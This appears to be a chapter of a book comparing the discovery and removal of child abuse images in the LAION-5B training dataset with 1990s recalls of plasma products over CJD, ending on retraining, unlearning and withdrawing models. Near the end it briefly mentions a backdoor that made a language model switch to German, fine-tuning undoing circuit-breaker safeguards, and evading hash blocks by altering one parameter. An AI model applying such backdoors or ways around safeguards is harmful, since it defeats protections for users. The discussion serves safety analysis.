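David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and described his methods in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). He compared the dataset with lists of hashes that child-protection organisations keep for known abuse images. He used both exact hashes and perceptual hashes, which can still match after someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. He also found candidates that were on no list by using classifiers and searching for images similar to the known ones.

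Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that the researchers did not view the images. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed the matches where it could. The search found 3,226 suspected items, according to 404 Media, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them.

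That is about one entry in 5.8 million. A random sample of 4,000 entries, the size of China's manual test, would have had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of including even one. Hash matching worked because it checked the whole dataset for something already known, much as NAT tests for a known genetic sequence.

### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It complains that it heard about the findings from the press only a day before the report came out, although Stanford had known for weeks or months (LAION, 2024). An earlier warning would have stopped some downloads. But the most urgent task was to get the images off the web, and Stanford did tell the child-protection organisations, as that task required.

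On 30 August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Staff had compared the dataset with about 16 million hashes from British and Canadian child-protection organisations and further hashes from Thiel. They removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. They did not need to open any links, because in early 2023 LAION had calculated a hash for every image to stop poisoners from swapping the pictures.

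LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then, but the bound applies only to images the organisations already knew about. Exact hashes also miss resized copies, and Thiel's wider search had found about 1,000 more candidates than LAION removed.

LAION also removed about 65 million other entries that its software had marked as suspicious. People who still have the old dataset can therefore delete every entry that is missing from the new one without learning which few led to abuse images.

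LAION can't make anyone do this, or know how many people have. An old list of links becomes less dangerous as websites take the images down, although roughly 1,000 links to abuse images still worked more than a year after LAION compiled the list. Taking an image off a website doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images too, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid them.

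### The models trained on it

Models stayed available longer than the dataset. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised LAION's improvements and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". Stanford had identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit images. People could still download it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, for eight months after the Stanford report. The company Runway removed it the day before LAION's re-release and described this as the planned retirement of models it no longer maintained.

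The dispute has since reached the courts. Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, reports on an American lawsuit against Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The plaintiffs say that people used the companies' tools to make sexual images of them as children. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Stability AI trained an early model on data containing explicit material, released it without adequate safeguards, and weakened later safeguards after users objected.

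Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports on a separate proposed class action, which alleges that xAI trains its chatbot Grok on abusive images that Grok generated. If this is true, searching web data for known images would not be enough, because newly generated images would not be on any list of known images. These claims are all unproven.

### Searching before training

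Large developers now look for abuse images before they train. In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of files from the public web, removed 1,098,047 that might contain such material and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, and Amazon retracted its reports on the other 99.6 per cent, which were false alarms.

Amazon had deliberately set a low threshold for a match, but the rarity of real abuse images explains much of this result. If Amazon scanned five billion files, for example, it wrongly flagged only about one in 4,600. False alarms still outnumbered real images by 250 to one. Losing a million harmless files does a developer almost no harm, whereas the surrogate test for AIDS would have excluded one ordinary donor in twenty.

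The false alarms did more harm to NCMEC. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* notes that Amazon's reports contained no information that could help investigators find offenders or victims. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* adds that they included neither the files nor their hashes. Because Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI", the public believed for months that AI had generated hundreds of thousands of abuse images, although none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images.

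In January 2026 Amazon said it didn't have the information investigators needed about where the files came from, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star. Amazon later gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images, so they were evidently traceable. NCMEC says Amazon's reporting improved significantly in early 2026.

Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they too had reported suspected abuse images from their training data. Anthropic said it had reported none, and Meta did not say whether it had found any. An NCMEC official described the reports from companies other than Amazon as only "a handful", but NCMEC now counts more than 12,000 reports, excluding Amazon's, of abuse material in training data in 2025. A company that reports nothing may have cleaner data or may be searching less thoroughly.

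### Recovering plasma products

Plasma manufacturers have also tried to recover products after distributing them, with poor results. GAO's *Blood Safety* (1998) covers the American market from December 1996 to April 1998. A recall removes a product that is defective or breaks the law, while a withdrawal removes one whose risk is minor or unknown, or one that the manufacturer chooses to take back.

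| | Recalls | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 12 | 38 |
| Lots | 33 | 1,001 |
| Vials sought | 166,127 | 2,129,261 |
| Vials recovered or destroyed | 63,691 (38%) | 61,386 (3%) |
| Main reason | Manufacturing or labelling faults | Donors with, or at risk of, Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease |

The 38 per cent figure is misleading because one recall, of an antibody product in syringes, accounts for three-quarters of everything recovered. The recovery rate for the other recalls is about 15 per cent, and rates for individual recalls ranged from 0.1 to 91 per cent. The figure for withdrawals may be slightly too low, because in most cases one manufacturer did not know how many vials of albumin had come back.

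Withdrawals of plasma products over Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) usually came too late. CJD is a rare and fatal brain disease that can develop for decades before symptoms appear. *Summary of Third Meeting Advisory committee on Blood Safety and Availability* (Nightingale, 1998) reports that Lawrence Schonberger of the CDC said at a federal advisory meeting in January 1998 that patients had used the vast majority of the affected product before anyone ordered its withdrawal.

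### Why one donor affected so many lots

Withdrawals of plasma products over CJD began in late 1994, after the American Red Cross learned that two of its donors had died with the disease. *Plasma derived products contaminated by CJD can remain on Market* (1995) reports that the Red Cross put all plasma products in its inventory on hold and withdrew certain lots. Three manufacturers soon announced withdrawals of their own.

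One donor could affect many lots because each donation might go into a different pool, and each pool yielded several medicines. If a donor gave plasma five times and each pool supplied five lots, a single diagnosis would affect 25 lots. The 38 withdrawals in GAO's data averaged 26 lots each. Manufacturers also sold partly processed plasma to one another, so one donor could affect several companies' products.

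The number of patients was even larger. The House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's *Protecting the Nation's Blood Supply from Infectious Agents* (1996) says that three Red Cross withdrawals covered more than 200 lots, and that each lot could reach 1,000 to 10,000 patients.

In December 1996 the FDA recommended withdrawing products if a donor had CJD or was simply at increased risk of it, for example because they had received growth hormone from human pituitary glands or a graft of the membrane that covers the brain. Manufacturers could still use plasma from donors with only one affected relative.

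There was no blood test for CJD, and the usual treatments offered little reassurance because scientists attributed the disease to a prion, an infectious protein with no fatty envelope.

At the January 1998 meeting, Robert Rohwer, who studied similar diseases in animals, estimated how common exposure must be. About one person in a million develops CJD each year, so if the disease takes 40 years to appear, about 40 donors in a million, or one in 25,000, will eventually develop it. The average pool had about 30,000 donors, so the expected number of these people in a pool is 1.2. The formula for contaminated pools then gives a probability of about 70 per cent that a pool includes at least one of them, so the meeting's summary is too strong in calling this "virtually certain". A patient who used products from three separate pools would have a 97 per cent chance of exposure.

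Withdrawals could therefore do little to protect regular users. They removed lots with plasma from a donor already diagnosed with the disease, but most other lots probably contained plasma from someone who would develop it later.

### How the FDA narrowed the policy

The risk from classic CJD was theoretical. Schonberger reported that nobody was known to have caught it from blood and that there were no known cases among people with haemophilia. Rohwer's experiments gave some reason for caution, since one of 22 hamsters caught a related disease from a transfusion, but he had so far failed to repeat that result.

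FDA advisers had disagreed from the start about whether to recall products made from pooled plasma. In December 1994 the agency's blood committee voted against a recall, partly because it feared shortages. Six months later a special panel recommended withdrawing the products, and the FDA took its advice.

By November 1997 there was a severe shortage of intravenous immune globulin, the type of product that had spread hepatitis C in 1994. In congressional testimony, Friedman (1998), then the FDA's lead deputy commissioner, said the withdrawals and related quarantines had probably contributed. He also cited manufacturers' efforts to correct problems in their factories. GAO found that recalls and withdrawals had recovered only about 1.1 per cent of the immune globulin distributed in 1997, which seems too little to cause a shortage. But three manufacturers said they had also lost 5 to 10 per cent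 of their production to CJD precautions before it left the factory. GAO did not verify those figures, but if they are right, most of the lost supply had never reached the market.

Manufacturers had predicted this kind of shortage in 1983, when they opposed automatic withdrawals over AIDS. Their prediction was more relevant to CJD, because in 1983 there was already good reason to think that blood spread AIDS.

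The FDA allowed companies to sell affected products with a warning about the risk, and one company did so during the shortage. In January 1998 the federal advisory committee asked for looser rules. The FDA's *Change to the Guidance Entitled "Revised Precautionary Measures"* (1998), issued that September, limited withdrawals of pooled products to cases where a donor had developed new variant CJD, the form linked to mad cow disease. The FDA later explained that shortages had seriously disrupted patients' care, and that much less was known about whether blood could transmit the new variant. The stricter rules for screening donors and withdrawing unpooled blood remained.

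European regulators took a similar position. EMEA's *CHMP POSITION STATEMENT ON CREUTZFELDT-JAKOB DISEASE and PLASMA-DERIVED AND URINE-DERIVED MEDICINAL PRODUCTS* (2004) says that the evidence did not support transmission of the older forms of CJD by plasma products, and that recalls because of those forms were not justified. Even for the new variant, FDA's *Potential Risk of Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease (vCJD) From Plasma-Derived Products* describes the risk from American factor VIII as most likely extremely small.

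LAION had a much stronger reason to withdraw its dataset, because the abuse images were illegal and harmed the children in them whether or not they affected any model. Researchers lost access to a useful dataset for eight months, but no patient went without treatment.

### Vials run out, but files don't

A patient can use a vial only once, and unused vials expire, so an affected lot eventually runs out even when a recall fails. That doesn't help people who have already used it. The House committee heard from a mother whose son had haemophilia and treated himself at home. The medical centre took six months to tell her about a recall, and by then he had used a six-month supply of the product. Someone could have used the lot number to reach him much sooner.

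Anyone who has a dataset or an open-weight model can copy it, so the share of copies recovered is a poor measure of success. If 97 of 100 known copies disappeared, anyone with one of the other three could replace them. There is also no reliable way to find everyone who has a copy. The EU's disclosure rules could reveal which companies used a large public dataset, but not who has downloaded or modified their models.

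LAION could remove the bad entries and keep about 5.5 billion others, whereas plasma manufacturers had to withdraw whole lots. A trained model is more like pooled plasma, because what it learned from a single image isn't stored in any particular set of its parameters.

### Retraining, unlearning and withdrawing a model

The surest way to remove the images' influence is to train a new model without them, but this is expensive and might not remove the ability to make abuse images. Fortune (2023) reports that the Stanford group thought the images in LAION-5B probably did affect what models could produce. But these images were a tiny share of the data, and a model that has learned from pornography and from ordinary pictures of children might be able to combine the two. The chess model handled check well without explicit training on it, which shows that related data can sometimes make up for missing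 examples. Developers who want to remove the ability would probably have to exclude much more than the known illegal images.

The old model would also still exist, and someone who wants to make abusive images has every reason to keep it because it is less filtered. Haemophilia patients, by contrast, stood to benefit from giving up untreated concentrate once a safer one was available.

Machine unlearning is meant to make a finished model behave as though it had never seen certain data, without the expense of retraining. Ideally, no test could distinguish the result from a model retrained without that data. It is not enough for the model to refuse a request, because it may still have the ability to fulfill it.

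The experiments on language models described earlier suggest that current methods often fall short of this. A little ordinary fine-tuning undid circuit breaking, which is closely related to unlearning. The suppression step that Glarou and Jaggi added to filtering lasted longer, but their models still caught up after training on very little medical text. Glarou and Jaggi also applied the step during pretraining, so a developer with a finished model couldn't simply copy the method.

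The corrective examples that Souly and colleagues used against their German backdoor worked better, and the model largely stopped switching to German. But this doesn't show that the behaviour would be hard to bring back.

Image generators may respond differently from language models. Abuse images are also harder to unlearn because many unlearning methods need examples of the material to remove, and a developer generally can't lawfully keep a collection of such images. Testing whether the method worked could mean trying to generate illegal images. Developers might have to target a broader category, such as all sexual images, and lose lawful uses.

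Whether withdrawal works depends mainly on who holds the model. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can shut it down for every user at once, which no plasma manufacturer could do with a lot already in patients' refrigerators. Removing an open-weight model from a popular site makes it harder for casual users to find but leaves existing copies untouched. Hosting sites could block uploads that match the withdrawn file's hash, but a user could get around this by changing a single parameter.
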